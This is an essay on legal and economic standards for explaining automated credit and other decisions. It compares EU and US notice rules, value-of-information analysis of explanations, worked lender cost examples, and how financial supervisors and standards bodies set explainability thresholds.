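The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to complex models in *Circular 2022-03* (2022). It concluded that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving "the specific and accurate reasons" for a refusal.

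The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, but the Act and Regulation B remain in force and support much the same conclusion. If a lender must give specific reasons for every refusal and its model makes that impossible, it breaks the rule each time it uses the model to refuse someone. The withdrawal matters more in borderline cases, where the lender can produce reasons but cannot show that they are accurate, because the CFPB no longer has a published position that lenders may not use such a model.

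### One applicant, several notices

Each rule would allow the lender to send a different notice to the applicant with the misreported card balances:

| Rule | What she might read | Would it lead her to the error? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | We used your payment record, recent inquiries, length of credit history and card balances. With low balances, you would have got the loan. | Yes |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The same, with the risks of automated scoring and an offer of human review | Yes, and a reviewer could correct it |
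| AI Act, Article 86 | A model scored your application and we followed its score. The main elements were your payment record and existing borrowing. | Perhaps, if she asks what "existing borrowing" means |
| Regulation B, four reasons | Late payment; recent inquiries; short credit history; high card balances | Yes |
| Regulation B, two reasons | Late payment; recent inquiries | No |

The European notice looks best partly because the lender chose a helpful counterfactual. It could have truthfully told her instead that she would have got the loan without the late payment and the inquiries. Even then, the CJEU would require the lender to let her understand which data it used, so the balances should appear somewhere in the notice. If they do not, she can request a copy of her data. She has to request the notice too.

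In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant must either give her the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Whether it may give only two depends on what counts as a "principal" reason. If her balances and short credit history were missing only because the lender had split their joint effect between them, she could argue that it left out a principal reason. The lender could reply that it had used an accepted kind of method. If the lender relied on a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

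### Truth and clarity

All these rules require a clear explanation, but they differ in how firmly they require a faithful one. The invented letter about unstable employment would break the GDPR as the CJEU reads it, because the lender must describe the procedure it "actually applied". This was partly the issue in CK's case, where the company's explanation about equal weighting was easy to follow but did not account for the profile that had lost her the contract. The letter would also break Regulation B, because the model never scored employment.

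Article 86 contains no comparable word. A lender could meet its plain terms by clearly describing the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A court would very probably infer that the description must also be true of the model, because people can't use a false explanation to defend their rights, but that requirement would come from the court's interpretation.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) tries to connect the AI Act to the technical literature. A legal expert sorted the Act's provisions by who receives an explanation and what it has to cover, and the paper ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match those provisions. It counts an explanation as faithful if it correctly shows that a model discriminates. A lender that sends out faithful explanations may therefore give an applicant the evidence to sue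 it, so the applicant has a reason to want faithful explanations and the lender has a reason to prefer vaguer ones.

Even where the law requires a true explanation, it does not set a test such as the lender's 59 redraws. It also does not always settle whether the explanation must concern the individual decision. Górski cites a Dutch appeal court that required only the factors' overall weights across all cases, and an Austrian court that took a similar view. Those weights would not help an applicant whose balances were wrong. The CJEU's judgment makes the two courts' position hard to maintain, because it extends the right to an explanation to cover the result of the decision. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, also reads the judgment as giving people a right to an explanation of specific automated decisions.

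### Are the explanations empty?

Górski doubts that more technical detail would help. He thinks that even the source code, the weights and the training data together would not tell a borrower what to do next. He calls the current arrangement a "regulatory fiction", in which firms formally comply with transparency rules but the customer gains nothing of substance. Developers built most explanation methods for other developers, to find bugs and improve models. When researchers showed lawyers such explanations, with the passages that had most influenced the model marked, the lawyers were unsure what to make of them.

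He proposes a justification instead. We ask a judge for reasons that support her judgment, not for an account of which neurons fired while she was deciding the case, and we do not accept "the expert said so" as a reason. A bank that relies on a credit score should similarly set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal. The Consumer Credit Directive sets a standard for such an argument, because it requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about a person's finances.

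Other 2026 work is consistent with this. SmarterArticles describes a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, which found that the literature meant to connect law and explainable AI mostly fails to do so.

An explanation with little detail can still let someone contest a decision, which *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on CK's case, presents as the purpose of an explanation. The applicant does not need to understand the model. If she reads that the lender counted her card balances as high when they were not, she can prove the error with a bank statement. CK did not understand the scoring either, but she could see that a very good score was inconsistent with a refusal.

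This is a good reply for people whose files contain a mistake. It is weaker for the rest of the 100 wrongly declined applicants, whose data may be correct but whom the model misjudged. An accurate list of factors gives them no factual error to dispute. They need to argue with someone about whether those factors justify a refusal, and Górski's proposal would help them more than a better attribution would.

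But a lender can write a persuasive justification for almost any decline, including one that the model made for other reasons. For example, an applicant might correct her balances, and the lender might answer that her late payment and recent inquiries justify the refusal anyway. That argument may sound reasonable even if the model would now approve her. She needs the faithful explanation to show that the lender has changed its reasons, and she needs the justification to challenge a bad reason that the model did use.

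Contesting a decision is also slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, which sent her dispute back to Vienna to be resolved. Few people would go through that for a €10-a-month phone contract, so a lender that sends inadequate notices will seldom hear about it from applicants.

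## Setting the required level from the stakes

The law sets a minimum, but the lender still has to decide how good an explanation must be before a reviewer acts on it. The usual advice is to base this on the stakes, meaning the harm a wrong decision would cause, judged by its size, its reversibility and the number of people affected. The ICO's *Task 1*, guidance on choosing explanations, puts a much lower burden of explanation on a system that sorts complaints for a luxury retailer than on one that sorts patients in a critical care unit. Supervisors who sort AI uses into risk tiers start from the same idea.

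Hardly anyone would disagree about the retailer, but the comparison doesn't establish how much explanation the lender needs. To decide that, the lender needs to know how the explanation affects reviewers' decisions. If reviewers would make the same decisions without it, it prevents no errors, however serious those errors are.

### What a piece of information is worth

In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is the best expected payoff with it minus the best expected payoff without it:

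value = R(with) − R(without),

where R is the average payoff of someone who always picks the best action given what they know.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. The payoff is −100 for getting caught in the rain without one, −50 for carrying one on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. If it rains on 40% of days, always carrying the umbrella averages −30 a day and never carrying it averages −40, so the best average payoff without any information about the day's weather is −30.

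Now suppose half of all mornings are cloudy, and rain follows 70% of cloudy mornings and 10% of clear ones. Someone who looks at the sky carries the umbrella only on cloudy mornings, at an average cost of 12.5. Looking at the sky is therefore worth 17.5 a day.

A thermometer might be worth nothing to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, even if temperature helps predict rain. Suppose it rains on 45% of cool days and 35% of warm ones, and carrying the umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above one in three. She would then carry it every day, with or without the thermometer.

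### Explanations as information

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the formula to explanations of AI models. Someone first has to specify the decision:

- The state is the fact that nobody knows yet, such as whether the applicant would repay.
- The signals are what the reader sees, which here means the file, the model's output and the explanation.
- The actions are the reader's options, such as upholding the decline or overturning it.
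- The utilities are the payoffs for each action in each state.

The calculation also needs data on how often each state occurs with each signal. A lender could collect this data by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally decline.

The paper's running example is a physician deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy on a healthy patient scores 0, and doing nothing scores a fixed amount in between. With that amount set at 0.5 and the odds estimated from hospital records, an ideal decision-maker who used each patient's data scored about 0.12 more than one who treated every patient alike, an improvement of roughly 25%. If that gap had been close to zero, no explanation could have helped much, and researchers could have learned this before designing one.

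For an ideal reader, though, the formula gives every ordinary explanation a value of zero. Guo and colleagues prove that someone who has the file and the output, and knows how both relate to the state, gains nothing from an explanation computed from the two, because she could have worked it out herself. Explanations can be valuable only because real readers fall short of this ideal. A reviewer with a few minutes may miss that the card balances matter, and the notice points her to them.

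For this reason the framework separates what an explanation could achieve from what it does achieve:

| Quantity | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Potential value | An ideal reader's payoff with the full case, minus her payoff knowing only the averages |
| Potential beyond what people already use | An ideal reader's payoff with the full case, minus her payoff knowing only the decisions that people made without the explanation |
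| Realised value | People's payoff with the explanation, minus their payoff without it |

Researchers can calculate potential value before anyone sees an explanation. The middle row requires a sample of unaided human decisions, and realised value requires an experiment that gives the explanation to some people and withholds it from others. Realised value can be negative, because an explanation can persuade people of the wrong answer. It can also exceed the potential value if people start out doing worse than someone who knows only the averages. In that case, telling them the averages alone would have helped.

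### Two experiments re-analysed

Guo and colleagues used the framework to re-analyse two earlier experiments in which people judged texts with help from a model. Participants in Lai and Tan's experiment decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Those in Bansal and colleagues' experiment decided whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
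|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Words highlighted by LIME | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Positive or negative book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Positive or negative beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |

The potential values partly explain the difference. People are bad at spotting deceptive reviews, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value, so an explanation could add a lot. In the experiment on judging whether a review is positive, which most people can do, the explanations contained almost nothing that people's own decisions did not already reflect. Guo and colleagues write that their method would have predicted this disappointing result. That prediction was made in hindsight about two experiments, but anyone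 designing an explanation can easily test people without one first and see what they miss.

Guo, Wu and colleagues tried something similar in an experiment, altering SHAP to show which facts add to what people already know. Participants who saw the altered version alongside ordinary SHAP values reduced their errors more than those who saw only the ordinary values.

Accuracy rose by seven points even when the highlighted words were chosen at random and so gave no information about the review or the model. At most about three of the ten points gained with LIME's highlighting can therefore be due to the words it picked out, and the intervals overlap so much that even those three are uncertain. Perhaps any highlighting made the model look more competent, so people followed its predictions more often. This would raise accuracy wherever the model is better than its users. The lender would not benefit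 in the same way, because its reviewers are looking for cases in which the model is wrong, and they would find fewer of them if they followed it more often.

A third demonstration bears on how long an explanation should be. A language model stood in for a human auditor and judged whether another model had learned from toxic comments, after seeing descriptions of one to five of that model's internal features. An ideal reader would have learned nothing more after three features, but the simulated auditor kept improving. It gained nothing from one or two features, and 2, 3 and 4 points from three, four and five. Human auditors might respond differently to a longer list.

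### The lender's month

The lender can work out the value of its own explanations in money. A wrong decline costs it 2,000 in lost profit. Overturning a correct decline costs 5,000, because the borrower defaults. Each review takes 30 worth of a reviewer's time. If every decline stands, the result is 0, and the other options count as gains or losses from there. Suppose the lender has tried reviewing all 1,000 declines with and without explanations:

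| Option | Wrong declines rescued | Correct declines overturned | Result for the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review without explanations | 30 | 20 | 60,000 − 100,000 − 30,000 = −70,000 |
| Review with explanations | 60 | 9 | 120,000 − 45,000 − 30,000 = 45,000 |

Without explanations, review loses money, so a lender that is free to choose does best not to review at all. The explanations are therefore worth 45,000 − 0 = 45,000 a month, or 45 per case. If a law or the lender's own policy required it to review every decline, the explanations would be worth 115,000 a month, the difference between review with explanations and review without them. This difference is the framework's realised value.

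The 45 is the most the lender should spend per case on producing, testing and reading the explanations. Reading time can use up some of it. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical decision support, time per case rose from 36.0 seconds without an explanation to 43.1 with the most elaborate kind. If the lender's reviews grew longer by the same proportion, each would cost about 36 and the explanations would be worth 39 per case. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences when people predicted whether students would drop out. Highlighting nearly doubled the time people spent on the model's suggestion and a written explanation roughly quadrupled it, although most people still spent only seconds on it. If explanations made the lender's whole review two and a half times as long, they would be worth nothing.

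The same figures give the lender a pass mark for its second requirement, the one about how many errors reviewers find. Review pays if

2,000 × wrong declines rescued − 5,000 × correct declines overturned > 30,000.

Each correct decline that a reviewer overturns cancels the benefit of two and a half rescues. If reviewers overturn nine correct declines, they have to rescue at least 38 of the 100.

This does not directly give a threshold for the redraw test. To choose between notices that hold in 80%, 95% or 99% of redraws, the lender would have to give each kind to reviewers and count the rescues and mistaken overturns. One more rescue a month brings in 2,000 and one fewer mistaken overturn saves 5,000, so the lender could then calculate what a stricter notice is worth.

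### Smaller and larger loans

Suppose the lender's loans were smaller, and both error costs shrank in proportion while a review still cost 30:

| Error costs, compared with the original | Review without explanations | Review with explanations | Value of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times | −38,000 | −15,000 | 0 |
| 0.4 times | −46,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The same | −70,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
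| Twice | −110,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |

Review with these explanations breaks even at 0.4 times the original costs, where a wrong decline costs 800 and a mistaken overturn costs 2,000. Below that, it loses money. Better explanations might lower the break-even point, but not below 0.15. Perfect reviewers, who rescued all 100 applicants and overturned nothing else, would save 200,000 at the original costs. At 0.15 times those costs, their savings would only just cover the cost of review. If a wrong decline costs the lender less than 300, no explanation can make it worthwhile to review every file.

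Higher stakes increase both the value of good explanations and the losses from reviewing decisions without them. The size of a loan, for example, is a poor reason to make a reviewer sign off on files she cannot judge.

The pass mark falls as the stakes rise. With nine mistaken overturns, reviewers need 38 rescues to break even at the original error costs but only 30 if those costs double, because the cost of their time matters less by comparison. A stricter pass mark makes sense when one kind of error becomes more expensive than the other. If overturning a correct decline cost 10,000 and a wrong decline still cost 2,000, 60 rescues and nine mistaken overturns would only break even.

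### What the calculation leaves out

All these results depend on the chosen payoffs. In the biopsy example, doing nothing has the same payoff whether the patient is sick or healthy, because without a biopsy the physician doesn't find out which. That is convenient for a demonstration, but a hospital that set its standard this way would be treating a missed disease as no worse than leaving a healthy patient alone.

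Some harm cannot be undone. An applicant who loses the house she was buying does not get it back when the lender corrects her file, and other people's gains do not compensate her. By contrast, the lender can make up the 2,000 it lost on one applicant with profit from the next, so averaging gains and losses across applicants makes sense for the lender. However high a price a firm puts on irreversible harm, enough small gains can outweigh it. It may be better to limit how often such harm may happen and apply the calculation only within that limit.

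The calculation also treats the 100 wrong declines as unrelated, but many of them could have the same cause, such as a credit agency that misreports card balances. A reviewer who traced one decline to that cause could save the lender thousands every month, so 45 per case would be far too low. But she might never notice the cause, because she sees one file at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that chose patients for extra care. Industry estimates put the number of Americans subject to tools of this kind at about 200 million a year. The algorithm's developers had chosen past health spending as a stand-in for illness long before any doctor saw a score. Since less is spent on Black patients who are equally ill, the algorithm passed many of them over. In a simulation, using illness itself raised the share of Black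 patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The lender's 2,000 covers only its own lost profit. Suppose each wrongly declined applicant also loses 3,000, for example by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate. Reversing a wrong decline is then worth 5,000 to the two of them together. With both losses counted, review with explanations gains 225,000 a month, and even review without them gains 20,000. The explanations are therefore worth 205,000 a month, of which 90,000 goes to applicants, who have no say in whether the lender buys them. A fuller count would also include the harm to borrowers who get a loan and default. A lender that counts only its own money will stop reviewing too early. The ICO tells organisations to consider the risks to the person who receives the decision.

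People will disagree about how bad such losses are. Guo and colleagues suggest comparing explanations across the whole range of possible payoffs. If one explanation helps an ideal reader more than another whatever the payoffs are, people can choose it without first agreeing on how bad each loss is. Often neither explanation will be better for all payoffs, and someone will have to decide whose losses count.

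Finally, a person may have a claim to reasons regardless of their value to the lender. The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* advises organisations to explain the basic rationale of any system that affects people, and who is responsible for it, even for minor systems such as product recommendations. Under the GDPR, a lender cannot skip the explanation because it is worth less than 45. The lender can use the calculation to decide how much to spend on explanations for its reviewers, in addition to those it owes applicants.

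### An emergency with no time to read

Requiring more explanation when the stakes are higher can be bad advice if delay is dangerous. Someone whose heart has stopped pumping because of ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm, needs an electric shock within minutes. An automated external defibrillator analyses the rhythm and indicates whether to give one. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, studied 3,723 Dutch patients who had collapsed in front of a witness, 62% of whom got their first shock from such a device. Each additional minute before the shock was associated with a 6% lower probability of leaving hospital alive. About half the patients survived, so if the delay itself was responsible, spending a minute reading an explanation would lead to about 30 more deaths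 per 1,000 patients. The explanation would have to prevent more deaths than that to be worth reading, and most bystanders could not have used it anyway.

People trust these devices because of how they perform in tests. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* lists the American Heart Association's standards, which require a device to recognise more than 90% of cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation and to withhold the shock in more than 99% of normal rhythms. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* reports that, in real resuscitations, the device recognised 94.9% of the rhythms that needed a shock and withheld it in at least 99.3% of the others. The analysis took five seconds when nobody was compressing the chest.

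The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, makes a similar distinction. Some software that advises clinicians is exempt from the device rules, but only if they can review the basis for its advice themselves. The FDA's January 2026 guidance does not extend the exemption to urgent decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for that review. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce the rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary test results, but it does intend to oversee the same software if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

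Giving people a little more time doesn't reliably solve the problem. According to *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), people rely more on a model when they have had little time to look at the case first, and time to think after the advice arrives makes them less likely to follow it blindly. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to give up their own answer for the model's. People also don't always use the time they have. In Spillner and colleagues' study, nobody was in a hurry, yet in 44.8% of cases participants spent less than five seconds on the model's suggestion and its explanation.

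For urgent decisions, the ICO recommends telling people how the decision will affect them and how the organisation tested the system. The organisation can do most of this in advance. A hospital can study a defibrillator before buying it and teach staff when it fails, and investigators can review the recordings after a death. The hospital and investigators may need a very detailed explanation, but it would be a mistake to require one from the person using the defibrillator.

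### When testing buys more safety

The other exception is unrelated to time. Sánchez describes a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before independent researchers had evaluated it. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

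The stakes are very high, so the usual rule would call for a fuller explanation with every alert. That might have helped doctors dismiss some of the false alarms, but it could not have helped the patients whose sepsis the model missed, because they triggered no alert. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so they had no way of knowing how many cases the model missed. Finding that out took a test across thousands of patients.

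Testing can also show that a system is good enough to use. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the other kind, an AI system chose which scans needed two readers and helped to detect cancers. The main danger was that more cancers would be missed and then surface before the next screening. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with the AI system and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI system and 73.8% without it, and the AI system raised no more false alarms.

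The trial did not compare testing with explanation, and the radiologists could still check the scans themselves. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer. But the health service could not have learned whether the new arrangement missed more cancers from an explanation of a single scan, however long.

The lender faces the same choice about where to spend its money. Suppose it tests the model more thoroughly instead of paying for explanations, and finds and fixes a fault. If the fix prevents 40 of the 100 wrong declines without approving any more defaulters, the lender saves 80,000 a month, compared with 45,000 from reviewing with explanations.

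If the lender then added the review, and reviewers still found 60% of the wrong declines, they would correct 36 of the remaining 60. With nine mistaken overturns and 960 files to read, the net result for the month would be 72,000 − 45,000 − 28,800 = −1,800. Once the model was fixed, the same explanations would be worthless to the lender as an aid to review, but the 60 people the model still wrongly declined would need their reasons as much as before.

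## Thresholds set by each firm and levels shared by all

So far the lender has set every level itself. It chose the 95% threshold for its redraw test and used its own profits to calculate how many wrong declines its reviewers have to find. Another lender with the same model could set different levels, and an applicant refused by both would not know which lender had held its explanation to the higher standard. Alternatively, several firms or agencies could use a shared reference level for the same class of decision. A reference level consists of a grade of explanation and the test for it.

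Financial supervisors have mostly let each firm decide how much explanation is enough. Shared scales exist outside finance, but they grade when people get an explanation or what they can ask, and don't measure how well the explanation matches what the model does.

### What financial supervisors ask for

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance documents on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple mentioned explainability by name. The others implied it, for instance by requiring validators to judge whether a model is conceptually sound, which is hard if nobody understands the model. Firms also have to apply the guidance more strictly to riskier models, and a model's opacity can raise its risk rating. Explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it, a result Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call ironic.

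Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may need to make firms set their own "acceptable explainability standards" for each relevant use. A stylised chart in their paper shows how complex the models for various uses are and how much explainability a supervisor might require for each. Both scales are relative, so a bank can tell from the chart that one use needs more explanation than another, but not how much either needs. The paper notes that the acceptable degree of explainability depends on the context and on who is assessing it, and that there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. Without such a measure, it would be hard to put numbers on the chart.

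In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, consulted on 12 practices for firms. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls them a "menu" and says they are not intended to set an international standard. It says firms should adopt more explainable AI "if appropriate and feasible", or consider compensating controls (safeguards such as tighter limits or extra testing).

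According to the FSB, a firm might accept an opaque model for detecting fraud if it catches more fraud, whereas credit decisions and insurance underwriting may call for greater explainability. If safeguards cannot bring the risk within the firm's own risk appetite, the firm should consider a more explainable model even if it performs worse. Because the firm sets its own risk appetite, it also decides the point at which it should consider switching.

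The final version came out on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers, and the practices were still voluntary.

US regulators are equally reluctant to set a level. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It replaced the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The new guidance contains no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law.

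The regulators reason that similar models can carry different risks at different banks, so practices that suit one bank may not suit another. To check whether a model is conceptually sound, a bank may use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. Each bank also sets its own performance thresholds for deciding when to repair or rebuild a model.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are new and changing fast. Banks have to rely on their general risk management for both. If a large bank scores applications with an ordinary statistical model and has a language model write the refusal letters, the guidance covers the scoring but not the letter-writing, although either step could introduce a false reason.

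Singapore's guidelines have a wider scope, covering all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued them on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such rules, the parts on oversight and risk management systems start in October 2027, and the controls over an AI system's life cycle start in October 2028. Fintech News Singapore's description of the November 2025 draft included explainability among the life-cycle controls, so firms probably have until 2028 to deal with it. Under the draft, firms were to assess how important the risks were and apply controls in proportion.

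Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, effective May 2027. Each institution rates the risk of its own models and matches its controls to the rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed the 2023 draft and noted its explicit expectation that validators make sure the relevant people could understand a model. In a report they also cite, OSFI and the Global Risk Institute base the appropriate level of explainability on what needs explaining, to whom, how important the use is and how complex the model is. Two banks could consider all four factors and still choose different levels.

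The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates comes closest to setting a threshold for all firms. Under its standards, a firm that does not fully understand a supplier's model must not consider it fit for purpose. Japan's regulator concedes that validation of such models may have to rely on the best information available, so the same model could be acceptable in Japan but not in the Emirates. The Emirati rule would be very strict if taken literally, since half of the firms in a British survey only partly understood the AI they used because it came from other companies. But the standards give no test for full understanding, so each firm has to judge its own.

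### Shared scales outside finance

Canada's federal government is more prescriptive about its own decisions than OSFI is about those of banks. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) applies to systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions such as whether someone gets a benefit. Before a department uses such a system, it fills in a standard questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The resulting score puts the system at one of four impact levels, to which the original directive attached these duties:

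| Level | Likely impact of a decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | A general one for common results, for example on a web page |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | On request, after a refusal |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | With every refusal |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | With every refusal |

At levels III and IV, a person must also make the final decision. Later amendments describe in more detail what an explanation should contain, including the system's role and the main factors behind the decision.

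A department with a level III system cannot decide that its refusals need no explanation. Since all departments answer the same questions, similar systems should also get similar levels. However, the score depends partly on safeguards, which may have nothing to do with explanation. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk gets a 15% deduction from its raw impact score. Level III begins just above 50%, so good safeguards can move a system with a raw score of 55% down to level II, where the people it refuses have to ask for an explanation.

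The directive is also much clearer about when a person gets an explanation than about how anyone should check it. Suppose a federal loan programme used the lender's model at level III. The applicant with the misreported card balances would receive reasons with her refusal, but those reasons might include only the late payment and the recent inquiries. The impact level includes no redraw test or other measure that would catch the omission of the balances.

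IEEE 7001, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, grades the transparency of autonomous systems, including both robots and software. It has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. Each scale runs from 0 to 5. The one for users is roughly as follows:

| Level | What the user gets |
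|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Documents that describe how the system generally behaves, with examples |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | An immediate answer to "Why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | An immediate answer to "What would you do if...?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation |

Most of these levels describe a feature that a system either has or lacks, so two assessors should usually agree on the grade. The difference between levels 3 and 4 would matter to the lender's reviewer. At level 3 she could ask why the model declined the applicant, and at level 4 she could also ask what it would decide if the card balances were low.

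IEEE 7001 does not specify which level a lending system needs. Someone else, such as a regulator or the lender, has to choose one and can then write it into a contract. The standard defines transparency as the transfer of honest information, but its levels do not set how often the answers must be correct. A system that answered "why" questions promptly but often wrongly could therefore be hard to tell from a good one by its level.

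### Project Noor

The BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks and supervisors, observes in *Project Noor* (2025) that new regulations demand explainable models in high-risk finance but that supervisors have "no common, practical playbook". It is building a prototype with authorities in Hong Kong and the United Kingdom to help supervisors check explanations themselves. The FSB also names the Saudi Central Bank as a partner.

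The prototype should let supervisors see which factors influenced a bank's decision and how sensitive the decision is to changes in them, and check whether the bank treats similar customers consistently. The project is meant to give supervisors "methods and benchmarks" to form their own opinions. The Hub does not aim to prescribe definitive standards, and banks would remain responsible for explaining their models.

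Benchmarks could still have a considerable effect. A supervisor who ran the same check at 20 banks would learn which had the weakest explanations and could ask them why. But supervisors in Hong Kong and London might accept different results from the same check, and a bank would not know in advance what result was good enough.

### Two firms and one explanation

Comparing thresholds is difficult even in a simple case. Suppose Firm A and Firm B buy the same credit model. Both decline the same man and cite his late payment and short credit history as the reasons. The model would approve someone with those two entries only if he had large savings and owned his home, and this applicant has neither.

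Among applicants with the same two entries, 20% have large savings and 20% own their home. Firm A redraws these facts independently, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of redrawn applicants have both. The other 96% are still declined, so the explanation passes Firm A's 95% threshold.

In reality, people with savings are more likely to own a home, and 60% of applicants with large savings do. Firm B redraws the two facts together, in the combinations found among real applicants, so 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of redrawn applicants have both. The decline stands in only 88% of cases, so the explanation fails even though Firm B's threshold is just 90%.

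| Threshold | Independent redraws (96%) | Realistic redraws (88%) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Pass (Firm A) | Fail |
| 90% | Pass | Fail (Firm B) |

The choice between the two thresholds makes no difference here, even though Firm A's looks stricter. The explanation passes both with independent redraws and fails both with realistic ones. The FSB warns firms that explanations may be susceptible to assumptions and to correlations between features, and in this case one such correlation decides the result. Two firms with the same threshold therefore share a level only if they also use the same test.

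Firm B has to improve its explanation. It can do so by adding that the applicant has no large savings, after which the decline stands in every redraw. Firm A sends the shorter notice, so the applicant learns that savings played a part only if he applies to Firm B.

No fixed correction would turn one firm's scores into the other's. If only 5% of applicants with large savings owned their home, realistic redraws would produce both facts in 1% of cases, and the explanation would score 99%. Firm A's test would then be harsher.

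Firm B has the better test of the claim that the stated facts are enough for a decline almost whatever else is in the file, because its redraws resemble the files that reviewers see. Independent redraws can produce combinations that hardly ever occur. But they take less work, and a validator looking for strange behaviour in the model may want some of those combinations.

Realistic redraws also depend on who applies. At a third firm, only 10% of comparable applicants might have large savings, and 60% of those might again own their home. The same explanation of the same decision would score 94% there. A shared level therefore has to specify the population as well as the method, or firms with the same model will get different scores for reasons unrelated to their explanations.

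The scores above come from so many redraws that chance hardly affects them. With few redraws, the way a firm allows for chance matters too. Firm A and the lender both have a 95% threshold, but Firm A accepts any score of 95% or more, while the lender wants strong evidence that the true share is above 95%. The lender's own test therefore requires a decline in all 59 redraws, and an explanation with a true share of 96% would pass it only 9% of the time. The two firms would usually disagree about this explanation even if they redrew files in the same way.

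### The case for leaving it to firms

Several industry bodies have asked regulators not to turn guidance into rules. Bank associations from Germany, Spain and the United States were among those that responded to the FSB's consultation (FSB, 2026). The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large financial firms, urged the FSB to stay principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral, and argued that authorities should not turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements (GFMA, 2026). It also welcomed the FSB's recognition that not adopting AI can create risks. In Singapore's consultation, the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association strongly supported the regulator's aim of promoting responsible AI while protecting consumers and markets (ASIFMA, 2026).

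These bodies speak for firms that would have to follow any rule, but the lender's own figures support part of their argument. With nine correct declines overturned by mistake, its reviewers have to rescue at least 38 wrongly declined applicants a month to cover the cost of review. Suppose a regulator made 38 the pass mark for every lender with 1,000 declines a month and the same costs of review:

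| Size of the error costs | Rescues | Result of review for the month | Verdict under the shared pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the lender's | 38 | 38,000 − 22,500 − 30,000 = −14,500 | Pass |
| Twice the lender's | 33 | 132,000 − 90,000 − 30,000 = 12,000 | Fail |

Under a shared pass mark, the firm with small loans would pass even though its review loses money, while the firm with large loans would fail even though its review makes money. Each firm could set a better pass mark using its own costs.

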